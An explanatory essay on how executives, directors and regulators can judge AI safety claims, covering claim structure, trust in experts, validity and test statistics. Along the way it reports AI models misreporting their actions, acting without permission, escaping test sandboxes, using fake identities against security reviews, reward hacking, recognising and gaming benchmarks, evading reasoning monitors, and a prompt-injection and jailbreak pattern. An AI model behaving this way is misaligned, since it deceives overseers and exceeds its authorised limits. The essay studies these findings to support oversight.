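# What technical understanding non-expert decision makers need to judge AI safety claims

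## What a safety claim asserts and who has to act on it

Executives, company directors, legislators and regulators decide whether AI systems reach the public, but most of them cannot test the systems themselves, so they rely on safety claims. A safety claim is a statement that a particular AI system, in a particular use, will not cause a particular harm more often than some limit, which the claimant may state or imply. Non-expert decision makers are people who have the authority to release, buy or permit a system but cannot personally check the technical evidence about it. There is no agreement on what they need to understand to decide well.

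On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Its researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The model had done badly in alignment tests, which check whether a system follows human intentions. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), it was more deceptive than its predecessor, including by falsely reporting what it had or had not done, and it tended to continue tasks without asking permission. It also sometimes tried to access outside tools when doing so could be unsafe.

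OpenAI set the standard, its researchers produced this evidence, and it made the decision a day before its annual developer conference, without needing approval from any outside body. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited the company with restraint but found it alarming that the choice was the company's to make, given how much money depends on having the best model on the market. He expected cynics to call the announcement a publicity stunt, but noted that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. A company's refusal to release a model is fairly easy to believe when it harms the company's own interests. Approvals are harder to believe, including the one OpenAI gave 25 days earlier when it released GPT-6 Astra.

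### The parts of a safety claim

OpenAI reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with that release, that the model was better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Anyone who wants to act on such a claim has to find six things in it: the system, the use, the harm, the limit, the evidence, and the inference that connects the evidence to the rest.

A product name alone does not identify the system that a safety claim covers. OpenAI ran many of its alignment tests on the model alone, without the filters and monitors used in the finished products, while the security firm Gray Swan attacked a version with safeguards switched on. Results do not carry over between these setups, or from one release to the next. GPT-6 Astra misled users less often than Sol had, but GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than the models before it.

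How a model is used matters for the same reason. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and sales software, and counted what went wrong. GPT-6 Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions was 6.8% without instructions on when to stop and ask the user, and 4.3% with them. Ordinary users get those instructions by default. Use may also begin long before customers see the product. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on wanting development to be safe inside the company as well as on shipping.

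A safety claim has to name the harm it covers. In the same workplace tests, with the same instructions, the model took no destructive actions but leaked data in 4.5% of cases. A vendor could truthfully advertise the first figure and leave out the second.

Decision makers also need a limit, the rate of harm above which the answer should be no. OpenAI compared Astra's 4.3% for unauthorised transactions with Sol's 7.4%, which shows that the model has improved but not that it is good enough. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does set thresholds for the gravest dangers, but it is an internal policy, as Fortune (2026) noted, and OpenAI can revise it. A limit also needs a unit, such as one attempt or a set number of attempts. Gray Swan's attackers tried to turn an agent against its user by hiding instructions in material it would read while working, such as a web page. Gray Swan put the chance that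 an attack would succeed at 8.5% over 15 attempts per scenario. The chance is lower for a single attempt and presumably higher for an attacker who makes more than 15.

Most of the evidence comes from evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, before or after release. In one OpenAI evaluation, testers gave models very hard hacking exercises that required breaking into a target and retrieving a hidden string. They also planted a second string in the surrounding test machinery, where it was easier to reach but where a well-behaved model should not look. The model Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted string in 55.4% of runs at its highest effort setting, while another model, Astra, never did.

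Zero attacks is a strong test result, but it is weak evidence of how Astra would behave in real settings. OpenAI warned that the result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary there, because the test involved two planted services during unusually difficult exercises. Validity is the degree to which a test result supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. A test can be conducted honestly and well, and reported correctly, and still have low validity for the decision being made.

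### From test scores to arguments

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The scoring rule can matter as much as the items. Longer answers tend to score higher on HealthBench Professional, a public benchmark for clinical uses, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.2 before the deduction and 64.7 after it. Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Little more than a year after the older HealthBench was published, OpenAI considers it close to the point where differences between leading models' scores are mostly noise.

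A developer publishes a system card with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. The card is often the most detailed account an outsider will get. The developer chooses what goes in and can change it later. On September 22, for example, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the original runs. But a developer can still be candid in a system card. OpenAI disclosed in Astra's that the model is harder to monitor than Sol because it is better at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read.

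A card reports findings and leaves much of the reasoning to the reader. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long had to make such arguments. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day it confirmed it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or reactors. Decision makers who ask for a safety case today should therefore expect a less complete argument than the name suggests.

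### Who decides, and what they can demand

A developer's directors have the most direct access to the evidence. They can ask management for any test result, question the people who ran the test and pay for a second opinion. American company law, especially Delaware's, also gives them a duty of oversight, which requires a good-faith effort to have a system for monitoring serious risks and to attend to what it finds. Directors may have to act before a model's release as well as at release, because a model can cause harm while it is still being developed and tested. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate precautions for research, use by the company's own staff and public release. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, also from OpenAI, reports that during internal cybersecurity tests, the company's models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems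 belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Executives who buy an AI system decide for one firm and one purpose. Before they sign, they can see only what the vendor agrees to show, so their power comes from negotiating the contract and being free to refuse the deal. Large customers can insist on test records and a trial period, but small ones may get only sales material. Buyers know their own customers and records better than any developer does, and they can try the product on them. Big purchases go to the buyer's board, which is one step further from the evidence than the executives who propose the deal.

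Legislators usually write the rules by which others will judge models that do not exist yet. Unlike customers, they can summon witnesses and give public bodies the power to inspect. Much of the advice they receive comes from the companies they would regulate. OpenAI, for example, has urged governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before deployment. This advice may well be sound, but legislators have little independent basis for judging it.

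Regulators apply the rules to particular companies, within the powers the law gives them. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself, but developers do not need its permission to release a model. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for the models the act covers and still uses its Preparedness Framework alongside it. OpenAI says the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, so a regulator and OpenAI's leadership could ask different questions about the same model. Jackson wants governments to also have the power to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

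### Why they cannot check for themselves

Lack of technical knowledge is the obvious obstacle, and many directors admit in surveys to knowing little about AI. To understand the planted-string test, a director has to know why the testers removed the safeguards, what a higher effort setting changes, and why they picked tasks that the model would almost always fail. But even a director with a doctorate in machine learning would face the other obstacles.

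A safety claim can change before the people who have to act on it next meet. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026 and revised it on September 9, 22 and 29. By the last revision, the next model had already come up for release and failed. A board that meets four times a year might not have met during that period.

Much of the evidence is also confidential. OpenAI found that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and outsiders cannot repeat the test without that material. Some of this secrecy is justified, because published test items end up in training data and published attacks help attackers. Even then, decision makers outside the company cannot have the result independently reproduced.

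Decision makers are left to ask the people who have the evidence, and those people usually want the approval. A vendor wants the sale, and managers who have spent a year on a product want to launch it. They can mislead without lying, because they choose which tests to run, which results to put on the first page and when to tell anyone about a problem. Jackson cites a case in which OpenAI's agents gained access to Australian government medical data and the company apparently did not inform officials for weeks.

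Decision makers can turn to outside experts, but experts do not always agree about what current tests show. On the same day that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its findings on GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. Jackson reported that in the institute's simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. Both results can be true because the two teams tested different situations, but they give a buyer opposite impressions of how well the model stays within its limits.

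In many of the institute's runs, the model appeared to know that it was in a simulation, and the experts must also decide how that affects the results. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, did not discount the attacks on that ground. He wrote that the model's reasoning was uncertain and that it attacked even targets it had described as real. Good results are open to the same doubt, because a model that can recognise a test may behave well because it is being tested. OpenAI lists this kind of awareness among the limits of its own favourable findings. People who work on these tests every day have not settled how to interpret such results, and a board cannot settle it by reading papers for an afternoon.

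### Three hundred tests and three reviewers

A smaller, more ordinary decision shows the same difficulty. Suppose a company wants to put an AI agent in charge of its customer service and needs its board to approve the purchase. The vendor reports no critical failures in 300 tests, and three outside reviewers agree that the product is safe to use. None of the directors has built or tested an AI system. Here are the directors' papers, sorted into the six parts of a safety claim.

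| Part | What the board has | What it still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| System | The vendor's agent | Whether the version on sale has the same tools and safeguards as the one in the tests |
| Use | Customer service | Whether the test conversations resemble those of its own customers, dishonest ones included |
| Harm | "Critical failures" | What the vendor counts as critical |
| Limit | Nothing | How many such failures the company could tolerate, and over what period |
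| Evidence | 300 tests without a critical failure, and three favourable reviews | Who wrote and scored the tests, and what the reviewers examined |
| Inference | "Safe to use" | How far the tests and reviews support that conclusion |

The right-hand column is long, and a phone call to the vendor wouldn't settle all of it. One can calculate how high the failure rate could still be after 300 tests with no failures, and how much three matching opinions should count depends on how the reviewers reached them. The directors might ask about everything in the column, or they might ask about none of it and vote based on the reviewers' reputations.

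One view is that the directors need to be able to judge sources by asking who the vendor and the reviewers are, what they stand to gain, and how often they have been right before. A second is that the directors should learn to judge the evidence itself, well enough to see what 300 clean tests leave open. A third is that they need less general knowledge but should show, before they vote, that they understand this particular decision and what would follow if the agent failed. A fourth is that they should rely on independent assessors (people or bodies outside the developer who examine its systems or safety evidence and report on them), so that the outcome depends less on what any director understands.

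## The view that decision makers should judge the source

A director who cannot assess a test of an AI system can still ask who ran it, who paid for it and how often those people have been right before. Philosophers call this second-order judgement, which means deciding what to believe by deciding whom to believe. Patients do this when they choose a surgeon, as do jurors when expert witnesses disagree. It appeals to busy people because questions about funding, independence and past accuracy apply to every model, and also to bridges and medicines, while the details of how one model was tested go out of date with the next release.

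Decision makers who judge the source face the novice/expert problem, which is how someone without expertise can justifiably decide which apparent expert to believe. In papers from 1985 and 1991, the philosopher John Hardwig accepted that laypeople can gain knowledge from experts, but argued that their trust is blind. They lack the expert's evidence, could not weigh it if they had it, and do not know what objections other experts might raise. On this view, if a board approves a product on a reviewer's word and the product is safe, the board was lucky that its reviewer was right.

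Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that Hardwig had given too little attention to the reasons a novice may have for thinking that an expert's reasons are good, even when the novice lacks those reasons himself. Goldman imagines someone with closed eyes listening to a stranger describe the passing traffic. The listener has some reason to believe the descriptions, but he loses it if he opens his eyes and sees that the stranger is wearing a blindfold.

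Warranted deference means relying on another person's understanding of a matter for reasons one can state and defend. Goldman lists five places to look for such reasons: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

### Arguments and credentials

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice cannot check it and exoteric if she can. For most directors, the claim that OpenAI's planted-string test measures respect for boundaries in general is esoteric. The claim that the tested version had the same safeguards as the version on sale is much closer to exoteric, since the vendor can confirm or deny it in a sentence and put the answer in the contract.

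Experts' arguments consist largely of statements that novices can't assess, so novices seldom get what Goldman calls direct justification, which means accepting a conclusion because one has good grounds for the premises and for thinking they support it. They can get indirect justification by watching how the experts argue. If one expert rebuts every point her rival makes and he never rebuts hers, novices may infer that she knows more, even if they can't assess the rebuttals. Goldman warns that fluency is a poor guide, because well-coached witnesses are fluent too. Thomas Grundmann, in a paper also called *Experts*, gives debating performance almost no weight, arguing that a quack can debate as well as a real expert.

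Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, proposes a test that depends less on polish. The test is whether someone keeps repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it, without responding to the refutation. In her example, someone denies that transitional fossils exist, a palaeontologist describes the fossils linking four-legged animals to modern whales, and the denier repeats the same sentence. An onlooker who knows nothing about whales can see that the denier has not answered the palaeontologist.

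Directors can try this test on a vendor whose agent runs on GPT-6 Astra. They could ask why the AI Security Institute's results for that model were worse than OpenAI's own. The vendor might explain how the two sets of evaluations differed, or it might just repeat OpenAI's figures. The test will not catch a wrong answer that addresses the question. Anderson concedes that a denier who said the early whales were reptiles would be wrong but would still have replied to the challenge.

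Goldman treats degrees, accreditations and work experience as appraisals by other experts. Anderson turns them into a ranking that starts with laypeople and rises through scientists in other fields and active researchers in the field to the field's leaders. She ranks statisticians above other outsiders when they are judging a field's statistics. In AI, the ranking is most useful for spotting mismatches between a source's expertise and the claim being judged. A firm that is very good at attacking AI agents may know nothing about whether an agent treats customers fairly, and a celebrated machine-learning researcher may never have seen a hospital's triage desk. The top of the ranking is less helpful than in climate science, because many leading researchers on advanced models work for the companies that build them.

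Anderson also marks people down for withholding data or methods without good reason, avoiding peer review, or going to the press before making their case to other experts. Most system cards look bad by that standard, though some of the secrecy is justified and a low mark isn't a sign of dishonesty. It does mean that a decision maker has to do without the outside scrutiny that a published drug trial has usually had.

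### How much agreement is worth

Anderson advises citizens to accept a consensus of trustworthy experts and to suspend judgement until there is one. She thinks anyone with a high-school education and a web browser can follow this advice on climate change. A search for "global warming" led her to Wikipedia and from there to a survey of the scientific literature, in which 75% of papers accepted human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it.

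No such literature exists for a model that came out three weeks ago. A board can withhold belief but still has to make a decision, because postponing the vote keeps the product out of use in the meantime. It usually has a handful of opinions to go on, like the three favourable reviews of the customer-service agent, and their value depends on how the reviewers reached them.

Suppose a reviewer says "safe" 90% of the time when a product is safe and 30% of the time when it is not. Approval is three times as likely if the product is safe, so it triples the odds of safety. A board that starts at even odds moves to 3 to 1, or a 75% chance that the product is safe. If three reviewers each examine the product and their mistakes are unrelated, their approvals triple the odds three times, to 27 to 1, or 96%. But if all three are repeating the result of one test, the second and third would have said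 "safe" whether or not the test was right, so their approvals add no evidence and the board stays at 75%.

| What the three reviewers did | Odds that the product is safe | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Each examined it independently and approved | 27 to 1 | 96% |
| All repeated the result of one test, which was favourable | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Each examined it independently; two approved and one refused | 9 to 7 | 56% |

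In the last row, one refusal cancels most of the effect of two approvals. These reviewers refuse only 10% of safe products but 70% of unsafe ones, so a refusal divides the odds that the product is safe by seven. If the vendor commissioned all three reviews and left the refusal out of the board's papers, the directors would see two approvals and calculate a 90% chance that the product is safe. They need to know how many reviews there were as well as what the reviewers concluded.

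Goldman's general condition is that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first expert when he is right than when he is wrong. In the extreme case, a guru's followers believe whatever he says, so their agreement adds nothing to his word, however many of them there are. The second expert can still rely on the first one's work. A reviewer is independent enough for her agreement to count if she reads a colleague's report, looks for flaws he missed, and would have withheld her agreement had she found one.

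Reviewers of an AI system can fail to be independent even if none of them copies another. They may all use the same benchmark or the same logs supplied by the vendor. They may also run separate tests, but if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves well for that reason, they will all make the same mistake.

David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that followers' agreement with an expert can add evidence. His example, as Alves and Posselt recount it in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, is a weather forecaster whose neighbours believe whatever she predicts because they know how often she has been right. The neighbours cannot forecast the weather, but they may be good judges of forecasters, so their trust in her can give a newcomer evidence that she is reliable.

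The same arithmetic shows how much a follower can raise the board's confidence by vouching for a reviewer. Suppose the board thinks there is an even chance that its first reviewer is a rubber stamp who approves 90% of products regardless of quality. His approval then has a probability of 0.9 if the product is safe and 0.6 if it is not, which raises the board's estimate that the product is safe only to 60%. Now a second firm, known to endorse only competent reviewers, adopts his verdict without testing anything. The board can rule out a rubber stamp, and its estimate rises to 75%. More followers of this kind cannot raise it further, because they vouch for the reviewer and know nothing else about the product. Goldman's condition is met here, since the firm is less likely to endorse a mistaken approval than a correct one. The example is therefore evidence against the slogan that followers are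 worthless more than against his formula.

Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the point persuasive for climate science, where even researchers who defer to colleagues know which colleagues to trust. In AI, the followers a board is most likely to meet are the vendor's existing customers. A list of hospitals that have bought a system is some evidence if those hospitals checked the assessor's record before buying, but almost none if they bought because of the list.

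### Interests and dissent

A reviewer who would say "safe" whether or not it was true is no more useful than a disciple, even if he is sincere. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations had unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. The companies' reports may have been right, since a firm might pay mainly for studies of drugs it expects to do well. A reader should still give less weight to a favourable report from a source that almost never produces an unfavourable one.

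AI developers have obvious interests at stake. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), they were trying to persuade investors that their businesses were sound and growing fast, while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks.

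Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more attention, and there were many in late 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on November 24, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their employers could safely release the most powerful internal models. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees told her they feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

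OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that the company's responsibility begins in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had recently accepted a delay in training a model for the sake of security. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson denied that staff have these doubts.

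Employees are worth listening to because they see evidence that customers never will, and because they are criticising the companies that pay them. But Mills's sources are anonymous, so a reader cannot look up their records or tell whether two dozen people reached the same worry separately or picked it up from a few colleagues. Goldman makes this point about rumours, which do not become more credible when more people repeat them. Some insiders have spoken under their own names. Fortune (2026) quotes one researcher, Marks, as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

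How a decision maker should use such reports depends on the decision. A retailer buying a customer-service agent learns little about the agent, because the doubts concern models that are not for sale. It learns something about how the people behind the developer's assurances may treat warnings from their own staff. The report is far more useful to a director of one of the two companies, since she can find the worried employees and ask them what they saw.

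Considering a source's interests helps decision makers less when both sides have the same interests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes how, in August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra over potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Anthropic had just said in a 186-page report that its most capable models would need no pause if the safeguards in the report were followed. Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public, so a legislator going by reputation would have expected the reverse. OpenAI's statement is easier to believe because the company was slowing the release of its own product. But both statements could be true, because the companies were talking about different models.

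### Track records

Goldman thinks an expert's past performance may be the best evidence a novice can get. He argues that a novice who cannot answer technical questions can still sometimes tell who answered them correctly, because a question can be esoteric (answerable only by experts) at one time and exoteric (answerable by non-experts) at another. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on the day anybody there can look up and see. A novice can therefore recognize that someone who keeps getting such questions right in advance must know something, without learning any astronomy herself.

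Events have already tested some AI assurances in this way. Until the summer of 2026, only a specialist could judge whether developers' test environments would contain their models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic then announced, about a week apart, that models had broken out and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The UK's AI Security Institute also documented 19 unsanctioned actions during its cybersecurity tests. In some of them, a model tried to set up false identities on the internet or to slip harmful code into open-source software. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the 19, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

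Those counts are of little use for comparing how dangerous the models are unless one knows how many runs each model had and how hard the tasks were. A company that reports its own accidents also looks worse than one that hides them. Good predictions are also harder to confirm than bad ones. If a developer says that its model will cause serious harm in fewer than one conversation in ten million, there may be no way to check before the model is obsolete. But the company's record of candour remains relevant from one model to the next. That record includes what the company said about its last few releases, what it later corrected, and whether it or somebody else found the mistake.

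### Levy's objection

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Neil Levy (2024) agrees that Goldman's five criteria are the right marks of a reliable expert, but denies that novices can apply them well enough when they most need to.

1. Novices cannot settle the technical question themselves, which is why they try to judge the experts.
2. For the criteria to justify trust, they must lead novices to the better expert even when the novices do not already know which institutions to believe.
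3. In disputes that last, both sides have fluent speakers, real credentials, allies, claimed successes and accusations of bias against the other side.
4. To choose between them, a novice must judge whose rebuttals are sound, which researchers lean too heavily on one another, whose successes are relevant and which money corrupts. Those judgements take expertise in the field.
5. When an expert in one field passes judgement on a dispute in another, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing, other people have good reason to distrust the verdict. A novice is at least as unreliable.

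He concludes that applying the criteria well takes the expertise they were meant to replace.

His best example is the independence of experts. Scientists rightly depend on each other all the time. A biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust, and co-authors often could not repeat one another's work. The healthy amount of deference varies by field, so an outsider who learns that most researchers rely on the same few results cannot tell whether that is groupthink or good practice. AI evaluation has the same difficulty, because shared tests make results comparable but also lead everyone to make the same errors. Opposing sides also accuse each other of conflicts of interest. Climate sceptics, whose own funding draws suspicion, say that scientists are chasing grants.

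Levy thinks that in practice people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. A board that trusts the AI Security Institute will trust a reviewer the institute recommends. Another board will trust a product because its longtime consultants favour it. Both may check credentials and funding with equal care, and if one ends up believing the wrong people, the fault lies in whom it already trusted. Levy's remedy is to change people's surroundings so that the signals they respond to match reliability more closely. In AI, one way to do that would be to give outside reviewers formal access.

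### What a defender can answer

Levy's examples are mostly long-running public controversies, such as climate change and the response to COVID. He remarks that if a criterion could have settled one of them, people would already have used it. That is plausible for climate change, but much less so for a product that reached the board only recently, because quite possibly nobody has yet asked the three reviewers whether they ran their own tests.

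The board can also question the reviewers. Goldman notes that a juror cannot investigate the witnesses' records, and a citizen reading about climate science is hardly better off. Directors can require each reviewer to state who paid for the review, who chose the tests, what the reviewer had access to and whether anyone else was asked and declined to approve. These are exoteric facts, which directors can learn without knowing anything about machine learning. In the worked example, learning that all three approvals were based on one test lowers the board's confidence from 96% to 75%.

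Exposing a bad source is easier than ranking good ones. Grundmann separates negative indicators, such as dishonesty, bias and a stake in the outcome, from positive indicators of competence. A negative indicator can be enough to stop a layperson relying on someone, but its absence is little evidence of expertise, because many honest and impartial people are not experts. Levy accepts that the criteria filter out some unreliable testimony, and that certain patterns of training and citation separate real experts from cranks, but he doubts that they separate real experts from sophisticated imitators. A defender of judging the source can accept all of this and still argue that a board avoids some bad decisions if it catches cranks, reviewers who approve claims without checking them, and shareholders who have not disclosed their stake.

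Nearly everyone who knows a new model well has some stake in it, however, so a board that excluded every interested source would have very little evidence. It has to discount such sources instead, and Levy expects novices to go wrong on questions like how much to discount them. Whether they do is partly an empirical question. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) object in *Non experts* that work in Goldman's tradition assumes novices are competent and unbiased, when experiments on how people choose experts could test that assumption.

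Levy's objection still mostly holds when two sources are both honest, well qualified and independent. In the disagreement between OpenAI and the AI Security Institute over GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI has more at stake, but this is only a slight reason to favour the institute, because OpenAI also published findings that reflected badly on it. A company that wants to use the model needs to know whose test situations are more like its own business. It can't learn this from either source's credentials, so someone on the board has to look at the tests.

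## The view that they should learn to judge the evidence

On the view that decision makers should learn to judge the evidence, they can examine tests without knowing how to build one. They need to understand a few ideas: how much a sample can tell them, how a small risk grows over many attempts, why most alarms can be false, and how a test can differ from the situation it is meant to represent. These ideas are part of AI literacy, which means general knowledge of how AI systems work, how they fail and how people test them, but not the ability to build or test one. Doctors and factory inspectors use the same ideas, which stay current when a developer releases a new model.

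Directors would compare the conclusion with the result behind it, but would not have to check that the testers did their work properly. In the customer-service example, the result is that the vendor's agent had no critical failures in 300 tests, and the conclusion is that the agent is safe to use. Anyone can see that the conclusion is broader than the result, but working out how much broader takes some practice and a little arithmetic.

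### From claim to test to conclusion

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI published a guide for policymakers who have to judge evidence about AI, *Validating Claims About AI* (2025). In it, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues ask what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the test matches the claim.

The first step is to decide whether the claim is about a criterion, such as arithmetic accuracy, which a test can measure directly, or an abstract construct, such as intelligence, which a test can measure only indirectly. The second step is to state the claim in full, and the third is to ask whether the evidence supports it. High scores in arithmetic are good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent.

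The guide applies these steps to GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions on which people with doctorates score only 65%. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives weaker support to the claim that the model can answer specialised questions across the sciences, because GPQA covers only three sciences and one question format. It largely fails to support some developers' claim that the model can reason like a graduate.

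People can stretch safety results in the same way, for example by treating OpenAI's planted-string test as proof that Astra respects boundaries everywhere. "Safe" is a construct too, so the board has to replace it with things someone can count. It could ask how often the agent gives unauthorized refunds or reveals one customer's details to another, and set a limit for each.

### Five types of validity

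For the third step, the guide lists five questions, each about a different type of validity. Its examples are about capability, but the questions also apply to safety.

Content validity is whether a test includes all the cases that matter. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked the safeguards of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. They found a single attack pattern that got the model to produce forbidden hacking material across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied, even in long sessions where the model used tools. A test made up only of single questions, however many, would have left out those sessions.

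A measurement has criterion validity if it agrees with a standard that people already trust. AISI uses an AI monitor to search the records of its hacking tests for cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that staff checked the monitor against examples of cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how much it misses. Without that check, a low count could mean either that the model rarely cheated or that the monitor missed much of the cheating. AISI still treats its counts as lower bounds.

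A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, or getting credit through a shortcut without doing the intended work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A regulator who used the first figure to judge how dangerous the model was would have relied partly on results it got by cheating. The problem also arises in tests of research skill. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted the answers.

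External validity is whether a result carries over to other settings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and of those that saw a cheat being accepted, 94% cheated themselves. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If a vendor tests its agent alone and then sells it as part of a team, the test results may be a very poor guide to how the product will behave.

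Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on a result. It is at risk when the results put some groups at a systematic disadvantage. For example, a fraud filter might be accurate overall but wrongly flag more customers who write in a second language than customers who don't. If the company closes every flagged account, the second-language writers suffer most of the harm from the filter's mistakes, and decision makers can't see this from the overall accuracy figure.

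### How much 300 clean tests can rule out

Suppose the customer-service agent fails in 1% of conversations. Its chance of getting through one conversation without a failure is 0.99, so its chance of getting through 300 in a row is 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 0.049. The vendor would get a clean record about one time in 20, and less often if the true failure rate were higher. Statisticians therefore say that 300 clean tests rule out failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence.

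The exact ceiling is 0.99%, or about 9,900 failures in a million similar requests. The agent may be far better than that, but the board cannot tell from these tests. An agent that fails once in 1,000 conversations would still have a 74% chance of no failures in 300.

| Independent tests without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out (95% confidence) | Failures in a million requests at that rate |
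|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A director can approximate the middle column by dividing three by the number of clean tests. The rule does not work once there has been a failure, but one critical failure in 300 tests would raise the ceiling only from 1% to about 1.6%. A vendor that reports one failure and explains it may be a better choice than one that reports none and cannot describe its tests.

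The calculation depends on the tests being independent. Suppose the vendor wrote 30 conversations and ran ten reworded versions of each. If the agent handles all versions of a conversation alike, the board has only 30 independent tests, and the ceiling is 9.5%.

Whether a 1% failure rate is too high depends on the harm. A shop could accept clumsy answers in one conversation out of 100, but not leaked card numbers. If the vendor's "critical failures" include both, the board needs a separate count for each.

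### Small risks over many attempts

A low success rate per attempt is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt to trick the agent has a 1% chance of working, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the firm's safety tests, includes a November 2026 competition in which people tried to make models break their rules. Attempts succeeded least often against GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%) and most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%). If every attempt were independent, an attacker would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts against Terra, and a 70% chance in ten attempts against Nemotron.

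Real attempts aren't independent, though. Entrants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average, yet only 1,179 of the 4,508 broke a model. Some must have been much more skilled or persistent than others. An average over all entrants therefore understates the danger a company faces from the best of them and overstates the danger from an ordinary annoyed customer.

### Why most alarms can be false

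Suppose the vendor also sells a filter that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones. A director might reasonably assume that most flagged requests are harmful. But if only one request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests divide up like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
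| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are correct, which is less than 1%. The filter wrongly flags a small share of harmless requests, but there are so many harmless requests that the wrong flags far outnumber the correct ones.

The filter could still be worth buying, because a reviewer who reads only the flagged requests will read about 1% of the traffic and find 95% of the harmful requests. But the filter would be a bad basis for closing accounts automatically, because more than 99 out of 100 flags would be wrong.

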